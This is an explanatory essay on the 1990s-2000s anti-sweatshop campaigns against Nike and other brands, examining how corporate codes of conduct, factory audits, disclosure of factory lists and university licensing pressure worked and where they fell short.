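# Anti-sweatshop campaigns and the limits of corporate codes of conduct

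## How branded clothing is made and how a code of conduct is meant to work

Anti-sweatshop campaigns are efforts by unions, students, churches and other groups to improve pay and conditions in the factories that make clothes and shoes for well-known companies. Campaigners use "sweatshop" to mean a factory with abusive or dangerous conditions. In the 1990s they targeted Nike and other brands, the companies that design and sell the goods. The brands responded with codes of conduct, which are written lists of labour standards that their suppliers must meet, and with inspections to check that they did. Scholars call this private regulation because companies or non-governmental bodies, rather than a state, write, monitor and enforce the rules. The clothing industry has used it for more than thirty years, long enough for researchers to measure its effects. Developers of advanced AI have more recently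 begun writing their own safety policies, and the clothing codes provide a long record of how well self-written rules work.

### From the brand to the factory floor

A brand usually owns none of the factories that make its goods. Nike began in 1964 as an importer of Japanese running shoes and has always relied on other firms to make its shoes, though for some years it also ran plants in Maine and New Hampshire. *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2006) traces where those firms were. As Japanese costs rose in the 1970s, Nike looked elsewhere in Asia, and by 1982 it bought 86 per cent of its athletic shoes from Korea and Taiwan. When costs rose there too, Nike urged its suppliers to open plants in Indonesia, China and Vietnam.

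In the mid-2000s, Nike's designers sent each new shoe design by satellite to a lead supplier, typically a large Korean or Taiwanese firm, which built a prototype. Once Nike approved it, the supplier faxed the specifications to its own plants in Southeast Asia, where production could start almost at once. According to *Superbrands, Globalization, and Neoliberalism*, the Air Max Penny, a fairly simple basketball shoe, had 52 components from five countries and passed through at least 120 pairs of hands. The supplier hired and paid the workers who stitched and glued the shoes.

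Clothing production is less orderly than shoe production. Garment factories are smaller than shoe factories and easier to set up, and most of Nike's clothing suppliers also sewed for competing brands in the same building. Fashions change fast, so an order might be small and might not be repeated. Sometimes Nike dealt with a factory through an agent or a licensee, which made it harder to see what happened there. The factory might also pass part of the work to a subcontractor. Nike's code forbids this without approval, but Nike's *Corporate Responsibility Report* (2004) put the share of audited factories that used unapproved subcontractors at about 5 per cent, a figure the company called anecdotal. Shirts from those subcontractors carried the same label as any others, even if no inspector had ever visited the workshop.

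At the end of May 2004 Nike had 830 approved factories, 731 of them with current orders. They employed about 625,000 people by one of the company's counts and more than 650,000 by another, most of them women between 19 and 25. Nike had 24,291 employees of its own, roughly one for every 26 factory workers. The 65 active shoe factories averaged nearly 3,800 workers each and the 497 active clothing factories about 640. During that financial year Nike placed orders with 122 new factories and stopped ordering from 34.

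Nike said the industry's standard practice was to place orders based on cost, delivery and quality, where cost means the price Nike pays for the product. Factories that met their targets got more orders. The supplier sets the wage, but pays it out of a price that the brand heavily influences. Florini (2003), in *Business and Global Governance*, described a similar split in authority, in which the brand effectively decides what a supplier makes, to what quality and by when, while the government of the country where the factory is located keeps control over working conditions.

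### The gap that codes were meant to fill

Those governments mostly have labour laws but enforce them weakly. *Monitoring Multinationals* (Seidman 2003) gave a reason besides a shortage of inspectors. A country that depends on foreign companies for capital, technology and access to markets has reason to fear that strict enforcement will drive them away. According to Seidman, developing countries were more likely to set up free trade zones, where national labour and environmental laws no longer apply, than to enforce the laws they had. Nike's shift of production from Japan to Vietnam shows that the fear was reasonable, although the company moved because of rising costs, not labour inspectors. There was also no international authority to step in. Florini recounted that every attempt since the 1940s to agree binding rules for cross-border business had failed.

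By 2003 there were more than 1,000 corporate codes of conduct, according to a World Bank study cited by Locke and colleagues. Some were general statements of good intent that nobody checked, which Florini called aspirational. Others set specific commitments and required outside inspectors to confirm that they were met. Social Accountability 8000, a standard that a non-profit organisation drew up with companies, auditors and human rights groups, is one of the stricter kind. It also covers whether pay amounts to a living wage, which most corporate codes leave out.

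From early on, critics argued that private codes crowd out government inspectors and unions, and that their real purpose is to shield the brand from legal liability and bad publicity. Defenders replied that many governments could not enforce their laws anyway, and that private inspection might strengthen public inspection where the state is short of staff. Florini noted that inspecting factories is difficult even for governments, and saw no particular reason to expect private inspectors to do it better.

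### The chain from public pressure to orders

Codes of conduct are meant to work in five steps. Public pressure leads a brand to adopt a code, auditors check factories against it, a corrective plan addresses the violations they find, and the brand then places more or fewer orders. Nike's 2004 system is a useful example because the company documented every step. Each step depends on an assumption that may not hold.

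Public pressure starts the process. News of bad conditions is supposed to drive away customers or investors, giving the brand a reason to act. This assumes that people with some power over the brand care about conditions in distant factories and will continue to care. The evidence on shoppers was not encouraging. In surveys, two-thirds of American consumers said they were concerned, but Florini noted that far fewer people show a preference for certified goods than claim to have one. Seidman added that boycotts work best against a visible brand with affordable substitutes, and better against shops that sell to college students than against Wal-Mart. Florini saw more promise in investors. American assets under some form of social or environmental screening grew from about $40 billion in 1984 to $2.3 trillion in 2001, although the most common screen only excluded tobacco shares.

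The brand then writes its code. Nike adopted its first in 1992. The March 2005 version bars forced labour and sets a minimum age of 18 for making shoes and 16 for clothing and equipment. Suppliers must pay the legal minimum wage or the prevailing industry wage, whichever is higher. They may not regularly require more than 60 hours a week, or the local legal limit if it is lower, and must regularly give one day off in seven. This approach assumes that the code covers the harms that matter to the people on the sewing line and that the brand has enough power over its suppliers to make them comply. According to the Institute of Development Studies' *Corporate Codes of Labour Practice* (2009), codes often fail to reach casual, migrant and contract workers. Data from Locke and colleagues suggest that Nike had a lot of leverage, since it took on average 47 per cent of a supplier's capacity, but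 more than half was left for other customers or unused.

The next step is a social audit, in which auditors inspect a factory's records and premises and interview its workers to check whether it follows the code. Nike's most thorough version, the M-Audit, covered more than 80 labour issues and took its staff an average of 34.5 hours on site. Confidential one-on-one interviews with workers took about eight of those hours, and checking working time and wages took another six and a half. The auditors also walked through the factory, read personnel files and questioned managers. An audit is reliable only if the factory looks the same that day as on any other, its records are true, workers feel free to talk, and auditors report what they find even when the brand or the factory is paying them.

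After an audit, the violations it found still have to be corrected, a step called remediation. At Nike, the factory's managers were to attend a closing meeting and draft a Master Action Plan, which listed every violation with who would fix it, how and by when. A factory that had underpaid its workers, for example, had to start paying the proper rate and repay what it owed them for up to a year back. The plan can work only if managers have the money and skill to make the corrections, and if the corrections last after the inspectors have gone. It also attributes the violations to the factory, when a deadline set by the brand may have caused them.

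The last step is to tie orders to compliance, which is meant to give factories a reason to follow the code. Nike graded its factories from A to D. A working week of between 60 and 72 hours could bring a C, while a single underage worker, a wage below the legal minimum or a falsified record could bring a D. Nike listed the grade with cost, delivery and quality in its "Balanced Scorecard", which its buyers were supposed to use when they placed orders. Nike reported that it dropped one Chinese supplier that had repeatedly broken the overtime rules and falsified records, after six months of action plans had brought no improvement.

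The assumption behind a code of conduct is that buyers will drop a cheap, punctual factory over its labour record, and that suppliers expect them to. Nike openly acknowledged that it was far from doing this. It had not yet set hard deadlines for factories with poor grades. A supplier that improved its labour record but not its quality or delivery could still lose its orders, while one that did well on cost and delivery but badly on labour would get help with remediation. A factory manager who read Nike's account would have had reason to put cost, quality and delivery ahead of labour standards.

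Richard Locke, the political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who led the research on Nike's data, told MIT News in 2009 that he had expected this model to improve conditions if it were better designed or funded, but that the research changed his mind. *Virtue out of necessity?* (2009), a study of a major clothing company and its suppliers by Locke, Matthew Amengual and Akshay Mangla, argued that the model rests on misguided assumptions. Two of these are about how much power global brands have and how audit information affects the behaviour of brands, suppliers and campaigners.

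### Outcome standards and freedom of association

Some items in a code are easier to inspect than others. Wages, hours, fire exits and minimum age are outcome standards, which an auditor can measure or look up. Scholars often call freedom of association, the right of workers to form and join a union and bargain collectively, a process right because workers can use it to win and defend the other standards.

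The core standards in Nike's code deal with matters such as age, pay and hours, often with a number attached, while the right to free association and collective bargaining appears only in the preamble, among the practices to which Nike's partners are supposed to be committed. The grading system was stricter, since a factory could get a D for denying this right where it was legal. But an auditor first had to detect the denial. Nike explained that this seldom happens because employers have subtle ways of discouraging a union, and because the right can really be tested only while workers are trying to use it, which may not be during the audit. In China and Vietnam, the law restricted independent unions, so Nike aimed only to help workers there find some parallel form of representation.

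Research on other companies' codes has found similar results. *The ETI code of labour practice* (Barrientos and Smith, 2006) assessed the codes of companies in the Ethical Trading Initiative, a British body run jointly by companies, unions and non-governmental organisations. The codes covered at least 20,000 suppliers and had benefited many workers, particularly in health and safety. A banana worker in Costa Rica reported that nobody could work without protective equipment any more and that sickness had become rare. The codes had made less progress on freedom of association and discrimination. The studies reviewed in *Private regulation and trade union rights* similarly found gains in safety and working hours but little effect on unions.

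Union members are in the factory every day and know whether the time cards are accurate. Nike itself expected to do less policing wherever workers and managers had an effective way to communicate with each other. A code that improves the fire exits but leaves out the union may therefore do real good, but it will still need inspectors.

### The Sullivan Principles

American companies had tried something similar in South Africa under apartheid, the system of legal racial segregation and white rule. Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister from Philadelphia, joined the board of General Motors after activists demanded black directors. In 1976 he invited the heads of large companies to help him write a code for their South African subsidiaries, and published it in March 1977. The Sullivan Principles asked companies to desegregate workplaces, canteens and toilets, give equal pay for equal work, train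 black employees and improve their lives outside work. The principles did not at first ask companies to recognise black workers' unions, apparently because several important companies refused.

In Seidman's account, companies signed Sullivan's code because of pressure from institutional investors. South African police fired on protesting students in Soweto in June 1976, and within a year American students were occupying university buildings to demand that their universities sell shares in companies with South African business. Harvard and others compromised by agreeing to keep shares only in companies that could show they were promoting reform. They needed a standard to judge this by, and Sullivan's was the only one available. Pension funds, cities and state legislatures adopted it too. Seventy-eight companies were reporting on their progress in 1977, and 112 of the roughly 250 American companies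 in South Africa were signatories by 1985.

Arthur D. Little, a firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, graded the companies almost entirely on what they told it. Managers, some of whose bonuses depended on the grade, soon learned that donations to black communities raised it, and they competed to pay for classrooms and ambulances. Nobody evaluated what the donations achieved. Sullivan later added freedom of association to the code, but as far as Seidman could establish, no one monitored it, and many companies with top grades never recognised a union of black workers. The share of supervisors who were not white did rise, from 3 per cent in 1977 to 16 per cent in 1993.

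Seidman acknowledged that the episode can be read in two ways. Outside grading clearly changed how managers behaved, which partly supports the case for codes. But companies accepted the principles, and later their stricter versions, only under sustained pressure from a movement that rejected the code altogether and wanted companies to leave South Africa. In 1987 Sullivan came to agree and called on the companies to leave, and the monitoring system lost its force.

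The clothing brands adopted the model under harder conditions. The Sullivan signatories were responsible for their own subsidiaries and affiliates, whereas Nike had to work through hundreds of independent firms. Campaigners also had a harder task, because apartheid was a single, glaring injustice and Seidman doubted that forced overtime or late wages could hold public attention for as long.

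## How the campaign against Nike moved the company from denial to disclosure

In the early 1990s Nike maintained that it was not responsible for the people who made its shoes. By 2005 it had changed its position enough to publish the names and locations of the factories where they worked. The company changed in stages, usually after more bad publicity, and each time it offered less than campaigners had asked for. Most of its responses did not address pay, the issue that had started the campaign.

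### Ballinger's wage surveys

Jeff Ballinger, a lawyer and former textile union organiser, spent nearly four years in Indonesia checking wages and conditions in factories that produced for foreign companies. *Cicih Sukaesih's North America Nike Tour* (Alex Fanshawe and colleagues, 2024) quotes an interview in which he described his first survey. In about 1989, he used roughly $25,000 from the American government's aid agency to check whether 70 factories around Jakarta paid the legal minimum wage, then less than $1 a day. Most of the cheating he found was in shoe factories that Korean firms ran for Nike and other big brands.

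Nike complained to the agency's staff in Jakarta, but the agency then gave him around $600,000 for a larger survey. By his account, his team interviewed about 160,000 workers. Many of them learned from the questions that they had a right to maternity leave or days off, and the number of strikes quadrupled.

Few Americans heard about any of this. Wilsey and Lichtig, in *The Nike Controversy*, date steady press criticism of Nike's overseas factories from 1991. But Bullert (2000), who studied the campaign's media strategy, counted only 21 American press articles from 1989 to 1995 that linked Nike to strikes in Indonesia. Ballinger guessed that the Indonesian press, under an authoritarian government, ran about 100 stories on strikes and underpayment in two years.

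Nike first answered that the workers were not its employees, a position that a lecturer at MIT OpenCourseWare paraphrased as "somebody else's problem". Nike was right that other companies employed the workers, but its answer left out its influence over the price that funded their wages. Trim Bissell of the Campaign for Labor Rights told AlterNet, in *Sweaty Sneakers* (2000), that activists struggled for years to get Nike to admit it had any control over factory conditions. Hannah Jones, later Nike's head of sustainability, told Abnett, in *Just Fix It*, that the company had been very defensive for four or five years and that this only fuelled the campaign.

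### A strike and a code

Cicih Sukaesih glued soles to shoes at Sung Hwa Dunia, a Nike supplier in Serang, West Java. In 1991 the government raised the minimum wage to about $1.25 a day, but the factory refused to pay it, and she helped organise a strike. Bob Herbert, a New York Times columnist who interviewed her in 1996, wrote that 600 workers walked out, but she told the BBC in 2017 that all 6,500 did. The strikers won a pay rise and free meals, but the police interrogated her, and in January 1992 the factory dismissed her and 23 others. An Indonesian labour panel ruled in their favour, but the labour minister overturned the ruling, and in 1996 the case was still before the Supreme Court.

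Nike adopted a code of conduct in 1992. Phil Knight, its co-founder and chief executive, later said he believed that only Levi Strauss already had one. In 1994 Nike hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young to audit factories against the code. Critics objected that Nike was paying its own inspector. Knight found this "pretty funny", arguing that accounting firms exist to be independent and that if they were not, the whole New York Stock Exchange would rest on a fraud.

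Investors can read a listed company's audited accounts, but Nike kept its factory audits confidential. The public saw one only because somebody leaked it in November 1997. Mother Jones reported in *Leaked Audit* (1997) that it described illegal overtime and unprotected exposure to toxic chemicals at a factory in Vietnam.

The code also set no specific penalty for violations, and a March 1997 report on Nike's Vietnamese suppliers argued that this made it look toothless. The report, whose recommendations Wilsey and Lichtig reproduce, proposed fines for suppliers, and dismissal for a factory's general manager after three violations. Some suppliers did little with the code beyond displaying it. *Nike's Achilles' Heel*, in Willamette Week, described Lern, a Thai garment worker who started in 1998 at a factory that sewed for Nike and other brands. She typically worked 15 hours a day and had to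 wear Nike's code on a string around her neck on every shift.

### Why campaigners chose Nike

Indonesian factories also made shoes for Reebok, Adidas and Bata. Ballinger chose Nike partly because he found the most violations at its suppliers, along with some of the lowest wages. He also thought he had more leverage over an American sportswear company than over General Suharto's government. In his view, Nike's most important product was its brand, which campaigners could damage at little cost.

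The story was also easy to tell. A pair of shoes might cost $120 in an American shop, more than two months' pay for the woman who glued it. Nike's contract with the basketball player Michael Jordan was reportedly worth about $20 million, or ten million days of work at $2 a day. One columnist called Jordan "the genial Pontius Pilate of American sports". Bullert added that a movement needs a visible villain, and that Knight, a billionaire with a carefully cultivated hip image, fit that role.

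Nike probably became a target more because of its fame than because of how much it manufactured abroad. The sociologist Tim Bartley found that companies relying heavily on foreign factories were not necessarily more likely to be targeted, according to *Study finds why some firms are named and shamed by activists* (Ohio State News). This limits how well public pressure can enforce standards, since a little-known company with equally bad factories may never face any.

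### The exposés of 1996 and 1997

In 1996 Ballinger began working with Global Exchange, a San Francisco human rights group with its own publicist. Together they brought Sukaesih to the United States for a five-city tour from 15 to 27 July. Universities paid fees for her talks, so Global Exchange needed to advance at most $1,500 for airfare. Herbert's column about her appeared three days before the tour began.

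She visited Nike's own shops, where reporters could watch her try on shoes like the ones she had made. Security staff removed her from the Portland shop. At the company's headquarters in Oregon, Knight refused to see her, and staff said they would call the police. Nike told its employees in a memo that it preferred to talk to groups that wanted constructive solutions, not those that ran "mean-spirited media campaigns".

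The coalition behind the tour demanded factory monitoring by Indonesian human rights groups, free unions, a living wage and an end to child labour. Sukaesih did not want a boycott because she feared her former colleagues would lose their jobs. By then the factory had new operators who reportedly paid the minimum wage, a little over $2 a day, but they had not rehired the 24 workers. Sukaesih returned in 1997 for a second tour, which included Canada and aimed to build lasting alliances with unions.

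Other companies were under pressure at the same time. In 1995 the National Labor Committee, an American labour rights group, campaigned against Gap over a factory in El Salvador that had dismissed union members. Gap agreed to independent monitoring there. In 1996 the same group revealed that teenage girls in Honduras worked 14 to 16 hours a day sewing clothes sold under the name of Kathie Lee Gifford, a television host. She wept on her own programme and, on the day Sukaesih's tour began, told Congress that two months earlier she had been "little more than an entertainer" (Gifford, 1996, *Testimony Before The U.S. House Subcommittee On International Organizations And Human Rights*).

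On 2 August, Gifford and Knight both attended a White House event where Clinton addressed business and labour leaders (Clinton, 1996, *Remarks Announcing Measures To Improve Working Conditions in the Apparel Industry*). Nike joined the coalition he convened to write an industry-wide code. It also set up a Labor Practices Department, which it said would check pay, overtime and hiring and supervise independent monitors. Neither step committed Nike to a living wage.

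In June 1996 Life magazine published a photograph of a Pakistani boy stitching a Nike football. In September 1997 *Study: Chinese Workers Abused Making Nikes, Reeboks* (The Seattle Times, 1997) reported allegations that Chinese subcontractors employed children as young as 13, for as little as 10 cents an hour and up to 17 hours a day. Nike had asked the human rights activist Andrew Young to review its factories, but Medea Benjamin of Global Exchange said the company was using him to "whitewash" them. Knight told shareholders that September, "We're running essentially good factories" (Sports Business Daily, 1997).

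### The promises of May 1998

Knight took a different tone in a speech at the National Press Club in Washington on 12 May 1998. He acknowledged that Nike's products had become "synonymous with slave wages, forced overtime, and arbitrary abuse", but he was describing the company's reputation, not admitting to the charges. Danielle Knight (1998), in *Nike's Initiative to Improve Factory Conditions*, reported the same day that he still denied human rights abuses. He also said child labour had never been a problem in Nike's history. Three years later, the company wrote that "we blew it" on its Pakistani footballs. It had placed orders in 1995 without realising that village contractors did the stitching, sometimes using child labour.

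Knight made six promises. The table gives a verdict on each as of 2001.

| Promise | Position by 2001 |
|---|---|
| Indoor air in every shoe factory would meet American workplace standards | Largely kept, though tests were not unannounced |
| The minimum age would rise to 18 for making shoes and 16 for clothing and equipment | Rule adopted, compliance uncertain |
| Non-governmental organisations would take part in monitoring, and Nike would publish summaries | Not kept |
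| Workers in shoe factories would have free school-equivalency classes | Partly kept |
| A small-business loan programme would reach 1,000 families each in Vietnam, Indonesia, Pakistan and Thailand | Large programme in Vietnam |
| Nike would fund university research and hold open forums | Begun, with limits on researchers' access |

The evidence comes mainly from the two opposing sides. *Still Waiting For Nike To Do It* (Connor, 2001) reviewed Nike's promises for Global Exchange, which had campaigned against the company for years. Nike gave its account in its annual reports and a longer report in 2001. Both sides had an interest in how Nike was judged, so the points they agree on are the strongest evidence.

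Nike and its critics agree that the air improved. In its 1999 annual report, Nike said that Tae Kwang Vina, the Vietnamese factory in the leaked audit, had switched entirely to water-based adhesives and spent about $500,000 on ventilation. It also said that its shoe factories had cut their use of petroleum-based solvents by an average of 80 per cent in three years. An outside monitor who had been highly critical of Tae Kwang Vina visited in December 1998 and noted progress in a public report. Connor accepted that Nike had made important progress on toxic chemicals, but he objected that managers knew when air tests were coming and could change the chemicals for the day. He also wrote that independent experts still found serious hazards when Nike let them in.

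Nike had trouble enforcing its higher minimum age, which did not apply to workers already legally employed. In October 2000 the BBC broadcast film of three workers at a Cambodian supplier who said they were under 15. Nike (2001) reported that it and its monitors then checked 3,800 employee records and interviewed the workers whose age was in doubt. They still could not be certain, because many birth records had been destroyed under the Khmer Rouge and a forged document cost about $5. The Cambodian government insisted that all the workers were of legal age, but Nike stopped production there.

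Nike did least to keep its promise of outside monitoring, which rights groups cared about most. In the *Corporate Responsibility* section of its 1998 annual report, Nike had set the goal of a global system to certify labour practices much as accountants certify financial results. By May 2001, according to Connor, it had contracted one non-profit organisation to audit one factory. Nike did publicly release research in Indonesia by the Global Alliance for Workers and Communities, a partnership it had helped to found. The researchers reported high levels of harassment that Nike's own monitors had missed, but had no mandate to verify individual complaints. Nike conceded in 2001 that it did not monitor "well enough".

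Nike expanded the free classes for workers, and by 1999 they ran at 22 shoe factories, about half the total. At Tae Kwang Vina, just over 400 of 10,000 workers had enrolled, which Connor attributed to most workers being unable to afford to give up overtime pay to study. The loan programme had helped more than 3,200 women in Vietnam start small businesses by 1999, with no defaults, though it mostly served people outside the factories. Nike also paid for a Dartmouth College survey of what workers earned and spent, and held a forum in Bangkok where it shared air-quality results with competitors. Connor wrote that Nike had nonetheless refused reputable academics access to its factories.

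### What Knight did not promise

None of the six promises raised anyone's wages. The New York Times praised the reforms as a standard for other companies, but The Christian Science Monitor, in *Nike's Good Start*, said they should include higher pay. Connor noted that Knight had also not promised shorter hours, support for unions or protection for workers who spoke to journalists. Workers in many factories were still working up to 70 hours a week under threat of dismissal, and Connor named more than a dozen factories or factory groups where he said Nike had failed to prevent the suppression of unions.

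Rights groups wanted a living wage, meaning full-time pay that would cover food, housing and other basic needs for a small family. Nike's goal in 2001 was for every worker to receive at least the legal minimum. It argued that there was no accepted definition of a living wage, and it reported the view that a company acting alone would raise its prices and end up creating fewer jobs. It also cited a University of Washington study that found minimum wages in the American Pacific Northwest covered only 40 per cent of the basic costs of one adult with two children. This was a fair point about how demanding a family wage would be, but it did not answer Connor's complaint that Nike workers' pay barely covered their own needs, let alone their children's.

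Nike reported that its Indonesian shoe suppliers had raised their lowest wages above the legal minimum four times during the financial crisis of 1998 and 1999. Real wages in Indonesian manufacturing also rose over the decade, though Harrison and Scorse, in *Moving Up or Moving Out?*, attributed the rise to campaigns combined with a higher legal minimum.

Knight told The Seattle Times, in *Nike chief falls short on pledge to labor* (2001), that he was proud of the company's "significant strides". But in its report for 2004, Nike reported continuing breaches of its code on freedom of association, hours, wages and harassment. The first three were among the demands that Knight had left out in 1998. Wages remain in dispute. In 2025, Global Labor Justice (2025) and two allied groups asked Oregon's labour commissioner to investigate alleged wage theft at Nike's Asian suppliers, including during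 the Covid-19 pandemic.

### Whether protest hurt sales

Nike's revenue fell by about 8 per cent, from $9.6 billion in the financial year that ended in May 1998 to $8.8 billion in the next. Ferrell, Jackson and Sawayda (2014) wrote in their teaching case, *Nike*, that revenue and share price fell by about 50 per cent in 1998, but the company's accounts rule out a fall that large in revenue.

Customer anger alone does not explain the timing of Nike's downturn. Sales grew by almost half from $6.5 billion in the 1996 financial year, a figure given in Stanford Magazine's *The Force Behind the Nike Empire*, over the two years in which the most damaging exposés appeared. Nike officials were already warning in September 1997 that American shoe sales had "slowed considerably". Stanfel's *Nike, Inc.: I Can campaign* listed competition from other sneaker companies and a growing market for casual shoes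 among the causes, along with the bad publicity. Asia was also in financial crisis. Nike denied that criticism of its labour practices contributed to the downturn.

Comparing many firms gives better evidence than one company's accounts. Bartley and Curtis Child studied campaigns against American firms from 1993 to 2000, using two methods that Economic Sociology outlined in *How does "naming and shaming" by Social Movements influence corporations?* (2014). Fixed-effects regressions compare each firm with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between firms. Event studies compare a share's return around an event with the return investors would otherwise have expected. According to Ohio State News, the campaigns lowered sales at specialised clothing and footwear brands, and major events hurt share prices, at least for a while.

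Soule (2021), a summary of research on protest against companies, reported that the 1990s campaigns reduced sales by 4.7 per cent and left stock returns 1.5 per cent lower than expected. Nike may have lost more or less than the average. But even if protest reduced its sales by 4.7 per cent, a good part of its 8 per cent decline would still be due to weaker demand. Protest probably reduced Nike's sales but did not cause the whole decline.

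Nike may have responded to the threat to its brand without waiting for proof of lost sales. Jones, who joined in 1998, told Abnett it was "no coincidence" that the company recruited her then.

### The factory list

For years Nike refused to say where its factories were. According to Ferrell and colleagues, it argued that campaigners would use this information for further attacks, not to help it solve problems. In 2000 it made an exception in response to student protests and named the factories that made clothing for universities. Then a lawsuit over its public statements, Kasky v. Nike, led the company to stop publishing responsibility reports until 2005.

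On 13 April 2005 Nike published the names and locations of all the factories then making Nike-brand products, more than 700 in total. According to SGB, an industry news outlet, it was the first major clothing or footwear company to do so. Jones said she hoped that other companies would follow and that brands would share the work of inspecting factories and correcting violations. In the report that accompanied the list, Knight called Nike's original response to its critics "bumpy" and took the blame for it. Outsiders could use the list to find the factories, but it did not include their wages or audit scores.

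Three other companies, including Levi Strauss, published their lists within the year, as the Maquila Solidarity Network reported in *More companies disclose factories* (2005). A published list lets a union or local group that learns of an abuse find out which brand to contact. It also lets brands see which suppliers they share, which matters because a factory manager may ignore a customer who buys only 5 per cent of the output. After a disaster, a list can show whose goods the factory was making. The Clean Clothes Campaign recalled in *Follow the Thread* that activists without such lists had to find this out by interviewing survivors and digging through rubble for clothing labels.

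Publishing a factory list is no longer unusual. Human Rights Watch (2019) cited an industry index in which 12.5 per cent of 40 brands published their first-tier factories in 2016, and 35 per cent of 200 brands did so in 2019. The percentages are not strictly comparable because the second group was much larger, but the number of companies publishing lists clearly grew. First-tier factories are a brand's direct suppliers, so a list of them can still miss an unapproved subcontractor.

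By June 2026, the Maquila Solidarity Network's (2026) directory of companies that publish their factory lists included Levi Strauss, Lacoste, Lululemon and L.L.Bean, with instructions for downloading each list. Because the directory omits companies that do not publish, it cannot show what share of the industry still keeps its factories secret.

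## How students used university clothing licences as leverage

The students whose protests led Nike to name the factories that made university clothing used clothing licences to put pressure on brands more directly than a shoppers' boycott could. An American university owns its name and logo, and a company that wants to print them on a sweatshirt needs a licence, for which it pays the university a royalty. The university can attach conditions to the licence and end it if the company breaks them. Under the terms given in Duke University's *Duke Severs Links to 28 Licensed Companies* (2000), the companies whose licences Duke ended lost the right to make, advertise or sell anything with its marks, and had to hand over their existing Duke goods for disposal.

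### Why universities were easier to move than shoppers

A boycott works only if a very large number of people hear about it, care, and remember it when they shop, whereas a university's licensing office makes one decision that covers every shirt with the university's logo. No company can get that logo anywhere else. *Developing Codes of Conduct for Manufacturers of College Apparel* (Nicklin, 1998) put the college market at $2.5 billion, within a sports-licensing market of perhaps $15 billion. *Taking the Pledge* (Galts, 1998) reported that the University of Michigan sold more than $100 million of such goods a year and Brown University about $1 million.

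Administrators were also easier to embarrass than company executives. They worked a short walk from the protesters and wanted their institutions to look principled. Debora Spar, an economist at Harvard Business School, told Galts that it was "a lot easier to make a university squirm than a corporation". Charles Kernaghan, whose National Labor Committee had exposed the factory that made Kathie Lee Gifford's clothing line, said companies could dismiss his group as a special interest but could not dismiss students that way.

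Students also hoped that a contract would outlast news coverage of sweatshops. In the Carnegie Council's *Speaking with a Unified Voice* (2000), a Brown student who represented United Students Against Sweatshops (USAS), the movement's national organisation, argued that a code would keep labour standards in the university's licensing policy even if public interest faded.

### The first university codes

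The University of Notre Dame adopted the first code in autumn 1996 and wrote it into its contracts with all 400 of its licensees. The code set a minimum age of 14 and pay of at least the local minimum wage, and it limited required work to 60 hours a week. The next year Notre Dame heard that one licensee might be using an abusive factory, so it wrote to all 400. Three replied that they had used the factory in the past. A fourth was still using it but said it had seen no violations. Notre Dame told that company to stop using the factory and took its word that it would deal with the problem. Nicklin's account mentions no remedy for the factory's workers.

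Student pressure led to the codes that followed, at Duke in March 1998 and Brown in April. Brown's Student Labor Alliance had asked for a living wage, the right to join a union and health benefits for workers' families. Larry Carr, the bookstore director who looked after Brown's trademarks, replied that much of this was not going to happen and proposed copying Duke's code. The students gave up their demand for a living wage. Suzanne Clark, one of their leaders, said that every semester is an upheaval for a student group and that "we needed to get something, fast".

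Carr sent the code to Brown's 100 licensees, and all signed except one, which was giving up its licence anyway because its Brown clothing sold poorly. The others risked little by signing, since Brown had no means of inspecting their factories. Carr said he would not fly out to look at one, and his job allowed 5 per cent of his time for licensing.

By October 2000 more than 200 colleges had codes of conduct. According to the USAS representative, most early codes had left out a living wage, the right to organise, protection for women from sexual harassment and forced birth control, and public disclosure of factory addresses. Students made the most progress on disclosure, and made it quickly.

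### The demand for factory addresses

In spring 1998 a 19-year-old woman from the Dominican Republic told students and officials at Brown about poverty wages and a lack of clean water at a factory that, she said, made caps for American colleges. The company she named told Brown it did not use the factory. Without a list of factory addresses, Brown could not easily tell who was right.

That summer Tico Almeida, a Duke student, went to El Salvador, Honduras and Nicaragua with seven students from other universities. They interviewed 200 or 300 workers outside the factories and heard about forced overtime and dismissals for union organising, but could not find out which factories made university clothing. Almeida argued that if companies published the addresses, human rights groups could watch the factories and report to the universities for free. Duke already collected addresses from its licensees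 but had promised to keep them secret. Jim Wilkerson, its licensing director, told Nicklin that the companies would never agree to full publication.

Most licensees agreed once their licences depended on it. In late January 1999, students occupied the Duke president's office for 31 hours (Magner, 1999, *Duke Agrees to Student Demands on Code of Conduct for Clothing Manufacturers*). Duke promised to seek the location of every licensee's factories within a year. Georgetown University agreed to full disclosure at 1 a.m. on 9 February (Academe Today, 1999). The protests eventually reached more than 100 campuses, according to The American Prospect.

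Duke renegotiated its contracts with 409 licensees and sent several reminders. In March 2000 it ended the licences of the 28 companies that had given incomplete factory addresses or none at all. Those companies had brought in about 8 per cent of its royalties. The other 93 per cent of licensees had complied.

### Nike's breaks with universities

Nike gave in gradually on disclosing its factory locations. In March 1999 it offered to name all its foreign factories and admit independent inspectors if its competitors did the same, according to the Feminist Majority Foundation's *Nike Makes Qualified Offer to Identify and Allow Inspections of Foreign Factories* (1999). Skemp's *Collegiate apparel sweatshops under fire* (1999) reported that in July a Nike employee was still saying that business partners wanted the locations kept private. According to AlterNet, Nike agreed that same year to disclose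 the factories that made university clothing.

Nike resisted more strongly over who should inspect factories. It backed the Fair Labor Association, which has companies on its board. USAS wanted universities to join the Worker Rights Consortium, which students and labour experts had designed without company representatives. Silverman reports in *Students Stage Sweatshop Protests at Colleges Nationwide* that in early 2000 students occupied the president's office at the University of Pennsylvania for nine days, and more than 50 police officers in riot gear broke up a sit-in at the University of Wisconsin. Students at Purdue went on hunger strike for ten days.

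Within three weeks that spring, Nike and Phil Knight withdrew money from three universities that had joined the consortium. The Los Angeles Times' *Nike Ends Pacts to Outfit Teams at 3 Schools* reports that Nike broke off talks with Michigan on extending a contract to outfit all its varsity teams and ended its deal with Brown's ice hockey teams, and that Knight cancelled a planned $30 million gift towards the University of Oregon's football stadium. Knight objected that the consortium excluded industry and served unions that wanted to bring manufacturing jobs back to the United States, according to Times Higher Education's *Nike pulls out of colleges*.

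Nike said the three decisions were unrelated and their timing a coincidence, but few people seem to have believed this. Non-governmental groups in the Fair Labor Association, the body Nike preferred, had no obvious reason to side with the rival body, yet they told Knight that many people saw the breaks as "punitive" (ILRF's *Open Letter to Nike by FLA-Member NGOs* (2000)).

The dispute showed that companies could also have leverage over universities. A company that only holds a licence pays the university and needs its permission, but a team sponsor also provides cash and equipment that the university may be reluctant to lose. After Knight cancelled his gift, Oregon's president repeatedly described Nike as a "world leader" in fair labour. Nike still outfits more than half of the football programmes in the top college division, according to Front Office Sports' *Why Is Nike Suddenly Part of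 Sorority Rush Season?*.

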